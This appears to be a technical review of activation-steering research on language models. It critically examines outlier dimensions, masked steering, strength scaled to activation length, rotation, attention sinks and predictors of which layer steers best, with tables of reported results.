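Without its outlier dimensions, Pythia predicted 11,116 different tokens instead of 7,504. When the researchers kept only the 36 outlier dimensions and zeroed the rest, it predicted 195 different tokens, and "the" made up almost a third of its predictions. The outlier dimensions therefore push the model towards common words, which is a sensible default, and the other dimensions override them when a rarer word fits the context.

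This pattern doesn't hold in every model. Zeroing the outlier dimensions barely affected OPT-13B and a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. In StableLM 12B, it reduced accuracy but also made the predictions less varied.

Timkey and van Schijndel found that the dimensions that dominate cosine similarity have very little influence on the predictions of GPT-2 and XLNet. They zeroed one dimension at a time, whereas Macocco and colleagues, who used different models and definitions, zeroed them all together and so could detect an effect that many dimensions share.

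Information about word frequency can mislead a probe. If malicious prompts tend to end where a common word is likely to follow, the probe could learn to detect that pattern instead of malice. Standardizing reduces this risk by making the outlier dimensions no easier for the probe to use than the others, without discarding them.

Removing outlier dimensions from the running model is riskier. Qiu and colleagues argue that outliers work with normalization to rescale all the other dimensions, so deleting the outliers disturbs the rest too. Macocco and colleagues found that most last-layer outlier dimensions are not outliers in earlier layers, so their results on word frequency may not apply to the middle layers. But single dimensions can also matter a great deal inside the model. *Embracing Anisotropy* (2026) reports that masking the most critical one in Qwen3-8B reduced performance by 51.3%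 on average.

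## Steering only the largest dimensions

Roh, Cho and Kim, who reported the 51-point drop in Qwen3-8B, argue in *Embracing Anisotropy* that very large dimensions are specialized parts of the model and therefore good places to steer. Their experiments show convincingly that the models they tested depend on a few of these dimensions, but the evidence that steering only the largest dimensions works better is much weaker.

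### Finding the dimensions a model depends on

The researchers took 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question. They used 50 to choose dimensions and 50 to measure accuracy. Then they set one dimension at a time to zero in every layer after the input embedding and measured accuracy again. Zeroing the dimension whose removal hurt accuracy most in each subject reduced average accuracy from 56.5% to 42.0% in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B, and from 73.3% to 22.0%, no better than guessing, in Qwen3-8B.

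This search needs a separate evaluation for each of Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. To avoid it, the researchers proposed an importance score that uses only activations:

$$s_j = \frac{1}{LN}\sum_{l,\,n}\big|\bar h^{n}_{l,j}\big|$$

Here $\bar h^{n}_{l,j}$ is the average value of dimension $j$ at layer $l$ over all the tokens of question $n$. The score is the mean of this average's absolute value over the $N$ questions and $L$ layers. For each subject, the researchers kept the 100 dimensions with the highest scores.

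On average, these 100 dimensions included 89% of the ten that did the most damage in the exhaustive search, and 79% of the top twenty. A random choice of 100 dimensions in Gemma would include about 4%. Picking dimensions by size is therefore a good way to find the ones a model depends on most, although most of the 100 are not among them.

### How much of the damage is real

Testing thousands of dimensions on 50 questions each and picking the worst exaggerates small effects. Suppose that zeroing a harmless dimension changes one answer in 200 from right to wrong and another one in 200 from wrong to right. The average effect is zero, but zeroing the worst of 2,304 such dimensions would usually appear to lower accuracy by six points, or three questions out of 50.

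The importance score avoids this problem because it never uses the questions that measure accuracy. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy dropped when the researchers ranked dimensions by the damage itself and when they ranked them by score.

| Rank of the zeroed dimension | Gemma-2-2B, by damage | Gemma-2-2B, by score | Qwen3-8B, by damage | Qwen3-8B, by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
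| 1 | 14.6 | 11.4 | 51.3 | 37.6 |
| 2 | 9.7 | 5.2 | 34.6 | 49.9 |
| 5 | 5.8 | 3.4 | 9.9 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 4.1 | 3.4 | 4.3 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 2.3 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.7 |

The largest drops are clearly real, since Qwen3-8B still drops 50 points when the dimension is chosen by score alone. But the damage in Qwen3-8B is concentrated in very few dimensions, and the fifth-largest has little effect, while in Gemma-2-2B the damage is spread across more dimensions.

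The same large dimensions also matter across subjects. In Gemma-2-2B, eight of the ten highest-scoring dimensions for high-school biology are also in the top ten for high-school mathematics, and the first four are identical. To test for specialization, the researchers replaced the subject's own dimension with the dimension of the same rank from another subject, chosen at random, and zeroed that instead. At rank 10, this lowered performance by 1.8 points, compared with 3.4 for the subject's own dimension. So there is some specialization below the top few ranks, but the researchers did not report this comparison for the top two.

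### Dimension 334

Dimension 334 of Gemma-2-2B ranks first in biology, mathematics, chemistry and computer science. Its value on the start token, averaged over layers, is about 2,048. In a question about cellular respiration, its value is 147 on "biology" and 138 on "Krebs". In a mathematics question, it is 147 on "mathematics" and 143 on "probability". The researchers conclude that the dimension marks the topic of a text.

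The dimension's value is only slightly higher on topic words than on ordinary words. In a question about lipids, its value is 148 on "lipids" and 147 on "biology", compared with 121 on "the" and 116 on a question mark. Most of its value on a topic word is therefore a high baseline unrelated to the topic.

The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini classify the 100 tokens with the highest values, instructing it to prefer subject-specific categories. In the biology questions, 84% were biological terms, and in the mathematics questions, 53% were mathematical. The paper doesn't give the share of such terms among all tokens. Dimension 2106 is a clearer case of specialization. Biological terms made up 73% of its top tokens in biology, while most of its top tokens in mathematics were general words.

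The importance score includes the start token. The researchers excluded special tokens only when classifying tokens. In a 100-token question, the start token adds about 20 to dimension 334's average. That dimension scores 115 in biology, where the fifth-highest score is 17, so it would rank first even without it. Dimension 535 depends much more on the start token. Its value is 932 on that token and at most about 15 on every other token in the two biology questions the paper shows. The start token adds about 9 to its average, and the tenth-highest score is only 11.

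### What zeroing a dimension removes

Zeroing dimension 334 removes both the nearly constant value on the start token and the smaller differences between other tokens. Losing the constant value could easily cause the damage, even though only the differences could carry information about the topic. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* reports that zeroing Gemma-2-2B's massive activations raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 8.05 to 101.73, while setting them to their average values left it at 8.05. Those experiments changed all the massive activations together, so they don't show how much a single dimension contributes.

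This matches what Sun, Chen and colleagues found in LLaMA2-7B, as described earlier. They also zeroed an equal number of median-sized activations, which did no damage. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports a similar contrast in ViT Tiny, a small image model. Zeroing its four largest activations reduced accuracy from 71.9% to 59.4%, while zeroing four random ones reduced it only to 71.7%. Such controls show that the large values matter, but a model can depend heavily on a value that never changes.

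A better test would set dimension 334 to its average value at each position. A drop in accuracy would show that the model uses the dimension's variation between tokens, and not only its constant value. Another test would zero the dimension everywhere except on the start token. Roh and colleagues report neither test. Testing Gemma-2-9B could also help, because zeroing its massive activations raises perplexity only from 6.38 to 7.09. If the damage in the smaller model comes from the start token, zeroing single dimensions should do much less harm in the larger one.

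The stronger claim, that large dimensions arise because the model specializes, also has a counterexample. McClendon and colleagues describe work by Park and colleagues, who changed the optimizer and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens without the usual outliers. So specialization alone doesn't force a model to develop large dimensions. When a model does develop them, they can still have a function, as Macocco and colleagues showed for predicting common words.

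### Steering with a mask

Critical Dimension Steering changes only the $k$ dimensions with the highest importance scores:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,(m \odot v)$$

The mask $m$ is 1 for those dimensions and 0 for the rest, so $m \odot v$ is the steering vector with all other entries set to zero. The mask depends on the model's coordinates, so rotating the residual stream would change which directions it selects.

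To improve accuracy in a subject, Roh and colleagues set $v$ to the average activation on questions the model answered correctly minus the average on questions it answered wrongly. They averaged over all tokens of each question, so $v$ has the length bias described in the previous section, and the mask keeps the dimensions where that bias is largest.

In Gemma-2-2B, the masked vector raised average accuracy by 3.09 points and the whole vector by 1.51. The masked vector did better in 34 of the 57 subjects and worse in 5, with 18 ties. If the two methods were equally good, the masked vector would do better in at least 34 of the 39 untied subjects only about once in 800,000 tries.

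But the comparison favoured the masked vector. For each subject, the researchers reported each method's best result on the evaluation questions. They tried the whole vector at ten strengths and the masked vector at the same ten strengths with each of five values of $k$, so the masked vector had 50 chances to get a good score and the whole vector had 10.

Trying more settings can by itself produce a gap of this size. Suppose steering has no effect on average, but each setting randomly shifts a subject's score by about one question, or two points. If the settings were independent, the best of 10 would show an average gain of about 3.1 points and the best of 50 about 4.5. Real settings resemble one another, so the bias from picking the best setting is probably smaller.

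The researchers also report results with the same $k$ for every subject, which gives both methods ten settings.

| Dimensions steered | Settings per subject | Average gain (points) | Subjects better / worse / tied against the whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1.47 | 20 / 16 / 21 |
| 200 | 10 | 1.61 | 23 / 17 / 17 |
| 300 | 10 | 1.86 | 19 / 12 / 26 |
| 400 | 10 | 1.86 | 18 / 14 / 25 |
| 500 | 10 | 2.07 | 21 / 11 / 25 |
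| Best of these for each subject | 50 | 3.09 | 34 / 5 / 18 |
| All 2,304 | 10 | 1.51 | – |

The masked vector is no better than the whole one with 100 dimensions, but with 500 it gains 0.56 points more, or about 16 of the 2,850 evaluation questions. A split at least as favourable as 21 to 11 would occur by chance about once in 18 tries, and 500 was the best of the five values. About two-thirds of the masked vector's reported advantage comes from choosing $k$ separately for each subject.

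The masked vector also had a higher average gain than the whole vector in four other models. In Qwen3-8B, the average gain was 2.42 points with the masked vector and 1.47 with the whole vector. In Gemma-2-9B, the masked vector gave an average gain of 1.40 points, while the whole vector gave an average loss of 0.14. But if the researchers tuned these models in the same way, the same bias applies to these results.

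Even a real advantage wouldn't show that large dimensions are the right ones to steer. The subject experiments don't include a mask of randomly chosen dimensions, so the benefit might come from changing fewer dimensions or adding a shorter vector. To distinguish these explanations, an experiment could choose $k$ and the strength on separate questions, then compare the result with random masks that keep the same number of dimensions and give a vector of the same length.

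### Choosing dimensions by their effect

A dimension that responds to a topic won't necessarily make the model write about it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) tested this in Gemma-2 models in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. They used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a large set of learned directions called features. For each feature, they measured how closely the words that activate it match the words it is expected to promote, and whether strengthening it makes those words more likely. Few features scored highly on both measures.

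One feature, for example, responded strongly to "primary". Strengthening it moderately had no visible effect, and strengthening it further made the model repeat "school". When the researchers discarded features with little effect on the output, steering improved two- to threefold. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also reports that choosing the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour is not the best way to steer it.

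The evidence that dimension 334 marks topics concerns only what it responds to. Roh and colleagues don't report the effect of raising it alone. Because it responds to biology terms in biology and mathematical terms in mathematics, there is no obvious reason that raising it would steer the model toward one subject over another.

Sparse steering can still work when researchers choose dimensions by criteria other than size. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, compared pairs of correct and incorrect answers and chose dimensions whose values were consistently higher or lower for the correct answer. They avoided ranking by size because activations tend to grow with depth, which makes layers hard to compare.

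Steering at most 100 dimensions inside the feed-forward blocks of Gemma-2-9B raised average accuracy on five reasoning and mathematics tests from 78.2% to 84.0%. Steering randomly chosen dimensions gave only 79.1%, so most of the gain came from the choice of dimensions. Choosing the dimensions with the largest differences between correct and incorrect answers gave 83.1%, so the size of the difference, rather than of the activation itself, may be a reasonable guide.

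*GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) found that a dimension's current value matters too. Its starting method, which scales steering according to a probe's output, reduced toxic continuations in Gemma-3 4B from 6.52% to 3.52%. Steering only the dimensions that reliably separated toxic from non-toxic examples reduced the rate to 2.06%. Steering a dimension only when its current value looked more typical of toxic text instead reduced it to 1.26%, and combining the two rules reduced it to 0.48%. Each method was allowed the same limited loss of general ability.

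In the same model, selecting dimensions only by how informative they were made steering less effective when the goal was to stop the model from mentioning a concept such as football. Selecting them by their current values did better in seven of eight comparisons across models, tasks and steering methods.

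## How hard to push, and on which tokens

The steering coefficient $\alpha$ is hard to interpret without knowing the activation's length, because adding the same vector rotates a short activation much more than a long one. Activation lengths differ between models, between layers and, because of massive activations, between tokens in the same prompt.

In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) steered the tense and aspect of verbs (such as "has driven" or "is driving"). They added a direction of length 1, multiplied by a coefficient $\alpha$, to the last token's activation at every generation step, and searched over layers and coefficients. Llama-3.1-8B needed coefficients of 5 to 25, and Qwen2.5-7B needed 100 to 250. Part of the gap comes from depth, because activations grow longer with depth in both models, and the best layers were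 11 to 19 of 32 in Llama but 20 to 24 of 28 in Qwen. The component that encodes the original tense grows roughly in proportion to the activation, so overriding it takes a larger coefficient.

### Activation lengths in four models

In *Steering Under Compression*, Bhandari and Wade (2026) measured the average length of the residual stream halfway through four instruction-tuned models. They then steered the models towards longer or shorter reasoning, again with vectors of length 1, so the coefficient equals the length of the push. The third column below gives the range of coefficients at which the models rarely produced endless, repetitive or empty text. The last column gives that range divided by the average length.

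| Model | Average length | Usable coefficients | As a fraction of the length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | −6 to 8 | −0.64 to 0.85 |
| Mistral-7B | 10.4 | −4 to 4 | −0.38 to 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 267 | −40 to 40 | −0.15 to 0.15 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 403 | −200 to 200 | −0.50 to 0.50 |

The largest usable steering coefficient varies by a factor of 50 between models, but by less than a factor of six when measured as a fraction of the average activation length.

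Simple geometry accounts for most of this. A push of length $\alpha$, perpendicular to $h$, turns it through an angle $\theta$ with

$$\tan\theta = \frac{\alpha}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

A push of length 5 turns an activation of length 10 by about 27 degrees, but a first-token activation of length 1,000 by only 0.3 degrees. At the average lengths in the table, the same push turns a typical activation by 28 degrees in Llama and by about 1 degree in Qwen. A coefficient from one paper therefore can't be carried over to another model unless the paper also gives the length of the activations.

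Bhandari and Wade don't specify which tokens their averages include. A first token with an activation of length 1,000 would add 10 to an average over 100 tokens, which is more than Llama's whole average. The Llama and Mistral averages therefore probably exclude the first token, or are taken over generated texts long enough to dilute its effect.

The Qwen average is harder to interpret. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) measured how much activation length varies across all prompt tokens at 75% of the depth. The standard deviation was 479% of the mean in Qwen2.5-7B and 140% in Llama-3.1-8B. In a 100-token prompt, a first token with an activation about 94 times as long as the others would produce the Qwen figure, and one about 17 times as long would produce the Llama figure. Including such a token would nearly double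 the average length in Qwen but raise it by only 16% in Llama.

This could explain why Qwen's usable range looks so narrow in the last column. Klerings and colleagues measured only the final token and also found longer activations in Qwen than in Llama, so the models do differ, but the difference may be smaller than the 28-fold gap between 9.4 and 267.

### Strength as a fraction of length

The simplest remedy is to make the push proportional to each token's length:

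$$h' = h + c\,\lVert h \rVert\,\hat v$$

where $\hat v$ has length 1. A perpendicular push with $c = 0.5$ then turns the activation by 27 degrees in any model and at any layer. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, steered this way because a fixed coefficient that is negligible in one model can be overwhelming in another. They could search the same values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models.

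Comparing models at the same raw coefficient can also be misleading. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) added difference-in-means vectors for concepts such as Paris to Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. With one raw coefficient for all models, steering seemed to work better in larger models. But that coefficient produced a push of 12% to 27% of the activation's length, depending on the model, with no clear relation to model size. When the researchers scaled the push to the activation's length and chose the layer and strength on held-out concepts, the trend was no longer statistically significant.

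The trend may still exist, since the corrected effect rose by 0.31 for each doubling of model size, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.73. The original result also depended on measuring only the probability of the target word. When the researchers compared the target with a control word instead, the trend lost significance even with raw coefficients, at 0.22 per doubling and an interval from −0.02 to 0.62.

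A relative strength still needs tuning. Wu and colleagues found that the effect rises with $c$ and then falls, because stronger pushes damage the model's predictions generally. With $c = 1$ and a fixed layer, the share of concepts that passed their tests varied between 25% and 88% across model sizes.

Averages can hide the steering strength at which outputs start to fail. In Bhandari and Wade's experiment, the median length of Qwen's reasoning rose smoothly from 203 to 258 tokens as the coefficient went from 0 to 40. Above that range, some outputs ran to the 2,048-token limit. Steering towards shorter reasoning hardly worked. The best reduction was 12% to 30%, depending on the model, and a slightly stronger push made the models stop at once and output nothing. These boundaries are approximate because the experiment used only about ten prompts per coefficient, but they show why a search over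 strengths should record the rate of failed outputs as well as the average effect.

Whether each token needs its own steering strength depends on the model and the tokens. The table shows Aparin and Gaintseva's figures for the standard deviation of activation lengths, as a percentage of the mean.

| Model | Last prompt token | All prompt tokens | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8% | 140% | 13% |
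| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7% | 479% | 11% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 53% | 100% | 21% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 9% | 126% | 90% |

In the instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models, the activations of generated tokens have similar norms, so measuring the norm once and using a constant coefficient is nearly the same as scaling the push for every token. Scaling matters more in Gemma for the last prompt token, whose activation norm varies much more. The two methods differ greatly when every prompt token is steered, because the first token's activation is unusually large and scaling makes its push proportionally large.

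### Rotation at a fixed length

Adding a steering vector to an activation usually makes it longer as well as changing its direction. Some researchers instead rotate the activation towards the steering direction without changing its length. They assume that an activation's direction encodes concepts, and that keeping its length fixed protects the quality of the text.

Aparin and Gaintseva tested both assumptions in seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The first held up well. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a linear probe that classified film reviews as positive or negative was 92.5% accurate on raw activations and 92.4% accurate on activations rescaled to length 1. A probe that used only the length was 53.4% accurate, close to guessing. Results for truthfulness and toxicity were similar.

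To test the second assumption, they turned every token until its cosine similarity with the steering direction reached a target $\gamma$, and varied the length separately:

$$h' = \beta\,\lVert h \rVert\left(\gamma\,\hat v + \sqrt{1-\gamma^2}\;\hat u\right)$$

Here $\hat u$ has length 1 and points along the part of $h$ that is perpendicular to $\hat v$. With $\beta = 1$ the length stays the same, and with $\beta = 1.2$ it grows by a fifth. Plain addition can reach the same direction. It takes a push of

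$$\alpha = \lVert h \rVert\left(\frac{\gamma\sqrt{1-k^2}}{\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}} - k\right)$$

where $k$ is the cosine similarity before steering. The second and third columns below follow from these formulas for a token that starts out perpendicular to $\hat v$. The other two give the measured perplexity as a multiple of the unsteered model's.

| Target $\gamma$ | Turn | Length after plain addition | Perplexity, same length | Perplexity, 1.2 times the length |
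|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6° | 1.01 times | 1.10 | 1.12 |
| 0.3 | 17° | 1.05 times | 1.71 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 30° | 1.15 times | 7.98 | 6.21 |
| 0.7 | 44° | 1.40 times | 151.8 | 83.5 |

Keeping the length fixed therefore doesn't preserve quality. At $\gamma = 0.7$, letting the vector grow by 20% nearly halves the perplexity, and plain addition that reaches the same direction also does much better than rotation, but a model whose perplexity has risen 80-fold is useless anyway. At $\gamma = 0.3$, the length makes almost no difference, and raising $\gamma$ further gains little. With the length unchanged, the average improvement on the steering tasks was 6.0 points at $\gamma = 0.3$, 6.7 at 0.5 and 3.5 at 0.7. Choosing a moderate angle matters far more than choosing between addition and rotation.

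RMSNorm removes a vector's length before the next block, so it may seem odd that length matters. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer vector has more capacity for information besides the steered concept. But $\beta$ scales the concept and everything else equally, so their proportions stay the same.

A more mechanical explanation, which Aparin and Gaintseva didn't test, is that later blocks add their outputs to the residual stream, and adding the same output changes the direction of a long vector less than that of a short one. The first block after the intervention receives the same input and produces the same output whatever $\beta$ is. If strong steering has made the outputs of later blocks unreliable, a longer vector limits the damage. Rotation to $\gamma = 0.7$ also shrinks everything perpendicular to the steering direction to 71% of its former size, while plain addition leaves it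 unchanged.

The researchers also compared methods that apply one setting to all tokens. Adding a constant vector worked about equally well whether or not they then restored the activations' original lengths. At high strengths, turning every token by the same angle gave much higher perplexity than adding a vector, even at the same average similarity to the steering direction. They attribute this to differences in how far individual tokens turn. The first token is an extreme case, since adding a constant vector hardly turns it, while a fixed angle turns it as far as any other token. The perplexity test runs whole passages through the model, so it would include this effect unless the researchers exempted the first token.

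Another rotation method, Angular Steering, turns activations within one fixed plane and tends to steer weakly. On Llama-3.1-8B, Xenos and colleagues scored how strongly texts expressed a target emotion, counting only settings that kept the text fluent and on topic. Angular Steering scored 18.1 out of 100, compared with 16.5 for the unsteered model and 58.6 for a difference-in-means vector with relative strength.

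### The last token or every token

Bhandari and Wade normally steered only the last token, which did not change MMLU accuracy at any strength. When they steered all positions as a check, accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.36.

Last-token steering can still do harm. The model answers an MMLU question in a single pass, so the intervention happens only once. In open-ended generation, each new token becomes the last one, so the intervention repeats hundreds of times. Bhandari and Wade concluded that MMLU couldn't detect the harm from this kind of steering and switched to GSM8K, where the model writes out its reasoning.

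The first token is also unlikely to have caused the drop to 0.36. In a model with massive activations, steering with a constant coefficient barely changes the direction of the first token's activation. It changes the direction of the activations at the question's ordinary tokens a lot, and the last token attends to all of those tokens in later layers.

Steering at one well-chosen token can work better than steering at every step. Klerings and colleagues had Llama repeat the sentence "It is snowing" while they steered it towards the past tense. Steering only the generated token just before the verb produced "It was snowing". Steering the last token at every step produced "It was a day", and steering the verb itself had no effect. Steering all the verb tokens in the prompt also worked, but not in a second task, where the model had to change the tense of a sentence. The researchers checked only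 two tenses and three sentences per task, so these results are only examples, but they suggest that steering at every step, though convenient, can reduce the quality of the output.

### Steering that diverts attention

Steering can also damage a model by changing which tokens it attends to. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, studied this in a method that adds a vector $r$ to the queries of each attention head and leaves the residual stream alone. If $q$ is the query and $k_j$ the key of token $j$, the score of token $j$ changes by $\lambda\, r \cdot k_j / \sqrt{m}$, where $\lambda$ is the strength and $m$ the size of the head. Softmax ignores any change that is equal for all tokens, so only differences count:

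$$\Delta_j - \Delta_l = \frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{m}}\; r \cdot (k_j - k_l)$$

where $\Delta_j$ is the change in the score of token $j$. Attention moves towards tokens whose keys point along $r$, whether or not they matter for the task.

The focus tokens for each head are the smallest set that holds 80% of its attention. In contexts of about 250 tokens, this set had fewer than 30. At $\lambda = 4$, steering towards power-seeking moved at least 10 percentage points of attention from the focus tokens to the rest in 31% of cases, counting each head at each step. At a slightly higher strength, the model wrongly wrote in 11 of 100 GSM8K answers that necessary information was missing. In one, it wrote that the cost of a pizza was not provided, although the question gave it as $15.

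This steering method works only through attention, so preventing all changes in attention would also prevent the steering. Luo and colleagues' method, SKOP, instead removes part of $r$. It first runs 4,000 ordinary prompts through the model and collects the differences between the keys of focus tokens and those of other tokens. It then finds the few directions that account for 90% of these differences (measured by squared length) and subtracts the component of $r$ along them. It does this only in the 20% of heads where steering disturbs the balance most. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

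| Method | TruthfulQA (steered) | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 46.1 | 75.2 | 66.3 | 70.5 |
| Steering the queries | 66.1 | 22.5 | 34.2 | 38.3 |
| The same, with SKOP | 65.9 | 66.6 | 65.0 | 65.2 |
| Difference in means in the residual stream | 76.8 | 14.0 | 25.0 | 27.5 |

Steering usually damages other abilities less than the table suggests, because the researchers chose the strength that steered best regardless of that damage and applied the residual-stream vectors at every layer instead of one. But SKOP also helped at a fixed strength, and the improvement didn't come from shortening the vectors. With SKOP, the average of HellaSwag and GSM8K was 62.6. When the researchers only shortened the vectors in the same heads to the length they had after SKOP, the average was 36.4, with nearly the same TruthfulQA score.

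SKOP also helped with long inputs. In one test, the model had to find a piece of information hidden in 16,000 tokens of text. It succeeded 98% of the time without steering. When it was steered to put its answer in quotation marks, it succeeded 73% of the time with ordinary query steering and 88% with SKOP.

Luo and colleagues don't discuss attention sinks, but their definition of focus tokens includes most of them. If the first token receives more than 20% of a head's attention, the other tokens together receive less than 80%, so the first token must be in the focus set. If it receives at least 80%, it is the only focus token. In such a head, SKOP protects the balance of attention between the sink and the other tokens.

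This makes the lost attention harder to interpret. Some heads may have attended less to the numbers in the question, while others may have attended less to the first token and begun to add irrelevant information where they normally add almost nothing. The false claims of missing information suggest the first problem, and SKOP reduced them from 11 in 100 to 1 in 100. Measuring attention to the first token separately would show how common the second problem is.

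### What steering does to the sink

SKOP doesn't carry over directly to the residual stream, where a push changes keys, values and feed-forward outputs as well as queries. Luo and colleagues' mathematics still helps to predict how such a push affects the first token. They show that, leaving aside position encodings, adding the same vector to every token's normalized attention input shifts all the keys equally, and these shifts cancel in the softmax. In the residual stream, however, the push is added before RMSNorm, which divides it by the size of the token's activation vector.

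Steering every position with a constant coefficient shifts the keys of ordinary tokens but barely moves the key of a first token with a huge norm. The shift cancels between the attention scores of ordinary tokens, but not between their scores and the first token's, so steering can strengthen or weaken an attention sink even though the first token barely changes. Excluding the first token from the intervention would therefore make almost no difference.

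With relative strength, all the keys shift by about the same amount, so the sinks should mostly remain. But the sink's value vector is normally close to zero, and at $c = 0.5$ the push would add a component to it roughly half as large as an ordinary token's value vector, if the head scales the steering direction like any other. Every head that attends to the sink would then write that component into later tokens. Rotating all tokens has a similar effect.

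These predictions follow from the normalization formula, and the studies above don't test them. Bhandari and Wade compared all positions with the last one, Aparin and Gaintseva compared lengths and angles, and Luo and colleagues varied the heads in their controls. None of them compared steering every position with steering all but the first. That comparison would need both a constant coefficient and a relative one, because the geometry predicts a difference only for the relative coefficient. It should also leave out any other token with massive activations.

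ZeroTuning, a method presented at ICLR 2026, changes how much attention a model's heads give to the first token, without retraining the model. If a head gives the first token 60% of its attention, doubling that token's weight before normalization raises its share to 75%, and halving the weight lowers it to 43%. This changes how much attention is left for the other tokens, but not how the head divides it among them. ZeroTuning adds nothing to the first token's vector, so even a large benefit from it wouldn't show that steering vectors should be added to that token.

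Until someone runs the missing comparison, it is safer to leave out the first token when steering with relative strength or rotation. Its vector contains nothing about the rest of the prompt, so there is little to gain from rotating it. Steering only generated tokens leaves it out automatically, and in instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models, one measurement of vector length is then enough to set the strength.

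## Does geometry predict which layer steers best?

Geometry can help to choose a steering layer, but the useful measures describe how consistent the training examples are at that layer and have little to do with compression. The best layers for steering behaviours such as sycophancy usually lie inside the compressed range, but that range covers about two-thirds of the network. For some tasks, steering works best near the end of that range or beyond it.

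Tan and colleagues found in 2024 that steering moves many inputs the wrong way, which started the search for a predictor. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found the same when they steered Llama-2-7B-Chat at layer 13. Across 36 datasets, about a third of the test inputs moved the wrong way, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% between datasets. Two properties of the training activations predicted which datasets steering would work well on.

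### Agreement and separation

Let $\delta_i$ be the difference between the activations for the two answers to the $i$-th training question, so that the difference-in-means vector $v$ is the average of the $\delta_i$. Directional agreement is the average cosine similarity between these differences and their mean:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{v\cdot\delta_i}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert\delta_i\rVert}$$

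It is close to 1 if every question gives nearly the same direction, and close to 0 if the directions scatter.

The discriminability index $d'$ measures how far apart the two groups of activations lie along $v$. Project every activation onto $v$, and let $m_+$ and $m_-$ be the means of the projections and $s_+$ and $s_-$ their standard deviations. Then

$$d' = \frac{m_+ - m_-}{\sqrt{\tfrac12\,(s_+^2+s_-^2)}}$$

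If both groups have a bell-shaped distribution with the same spread, a threshold halfway between them classifies 69% of activations correctly at $d' = 1$, 84% at 2 and over 99% at 5.

Datasets with higher agreement or higher $d'$ had larger steering effects and fewer inputs that moved the wrong way. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, measured how strong such links are in six Qwen, Gemma and Llama models, with 38 datasets and many layers. They used directional agreement and a signal-to-noise ratio:

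$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\lVert v\rVert^2}{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_+ + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma_-}$$

The denominator is the total variance of the two groups. The ratio resembles the square of $d'$, but it counts variation in every direction as noise, while $d'$ counts only variation along $v$.

They measured success by how quickly the gap between the model's scores for the two answers grew with steering strength. Depending on the model, this rate had a correlation of 0.69 to 0.82 with the signal-to-noise ratio and 0.63 to 0.82 with directional agreement. The intrinsic dimension of the differences $\delta_i$ was a poor predictor, with a correlation of 0.16 to 0.39.

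These correlations combine differences between datasets with differences between layers, but only differences between layers matter for choosing a layer. After the researchers subtracted each dataset's average, the rank correlation was 0.56 for both the signal-to-noise ratio and directional agreement. When they subtracted each layer's average instead, it was 0.72 for the signal-to-noise ratio and 0.71 for directional agreement. The measures therefore seem better at ranking behaviours than at ranking layers, although the ordinary correlation for the signal-to-noise ratio was 0.74 after either subtraction. Some of the correlation across layers may also come from very early layers, where I would expect both separation and steering to be weak.

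### Why consistent examples help

Bhattarai and Alhanai suggest that separation predicts steering because it shows how close $v$ is to the direction the model uses. They tested this on artificial activations built from a set of known directions, with positive and negative examples that differed systematically along only one direction. The rank correlation between the signal-to-noise ratio and the closeness of $v$ to that direction was 0.91.

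In this artificial setting, all the other directions average out with enough examples, so $v$ misses the target only because of sampling noise. Real steering vectors seem to fail for other reasons. Braun and colleagues found that vectors built from 200 to 500 examples hardly changed when they resampled the examples, with cosine similarities above 0.99. The vectors from some datasets still steered badly, and more data of the same kind would not help them.

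Each behaviour may also not have one true direction. Vectors trained for the same behaviour with different prompt formats had cosine similarities of 0.07 to 0.86, but they steered about equally well. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, concludes that adding a fixed vector is too simple for behaviours that the model represents non-linearly.

### Choosing a layer by $d'$

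Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, tested $d'$ as a way to choose layers. They steered Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B towards five behaviours, including sycophancy and hallucination, at every layer from 10 to 31 and with five strengths, for a total of 110 runs per model and behaviour. They then checked how much of the best layer's improvement they would have got by trying only the layer with the highest $d'$ (5 runs) or the top three (15 runs). The table gives the median over the 15 combinations of model and behaviour.

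| Activations used for the vector | Highest $d'$ | Best of the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Answer letter in multiple-choice questions | 83% | 97% |
| Average over the tokens of a free-text response | 89% | 100% |
| Last token before a free-text response | 80% | 99% |
| Last token of a free-text response | 33% | 90% |

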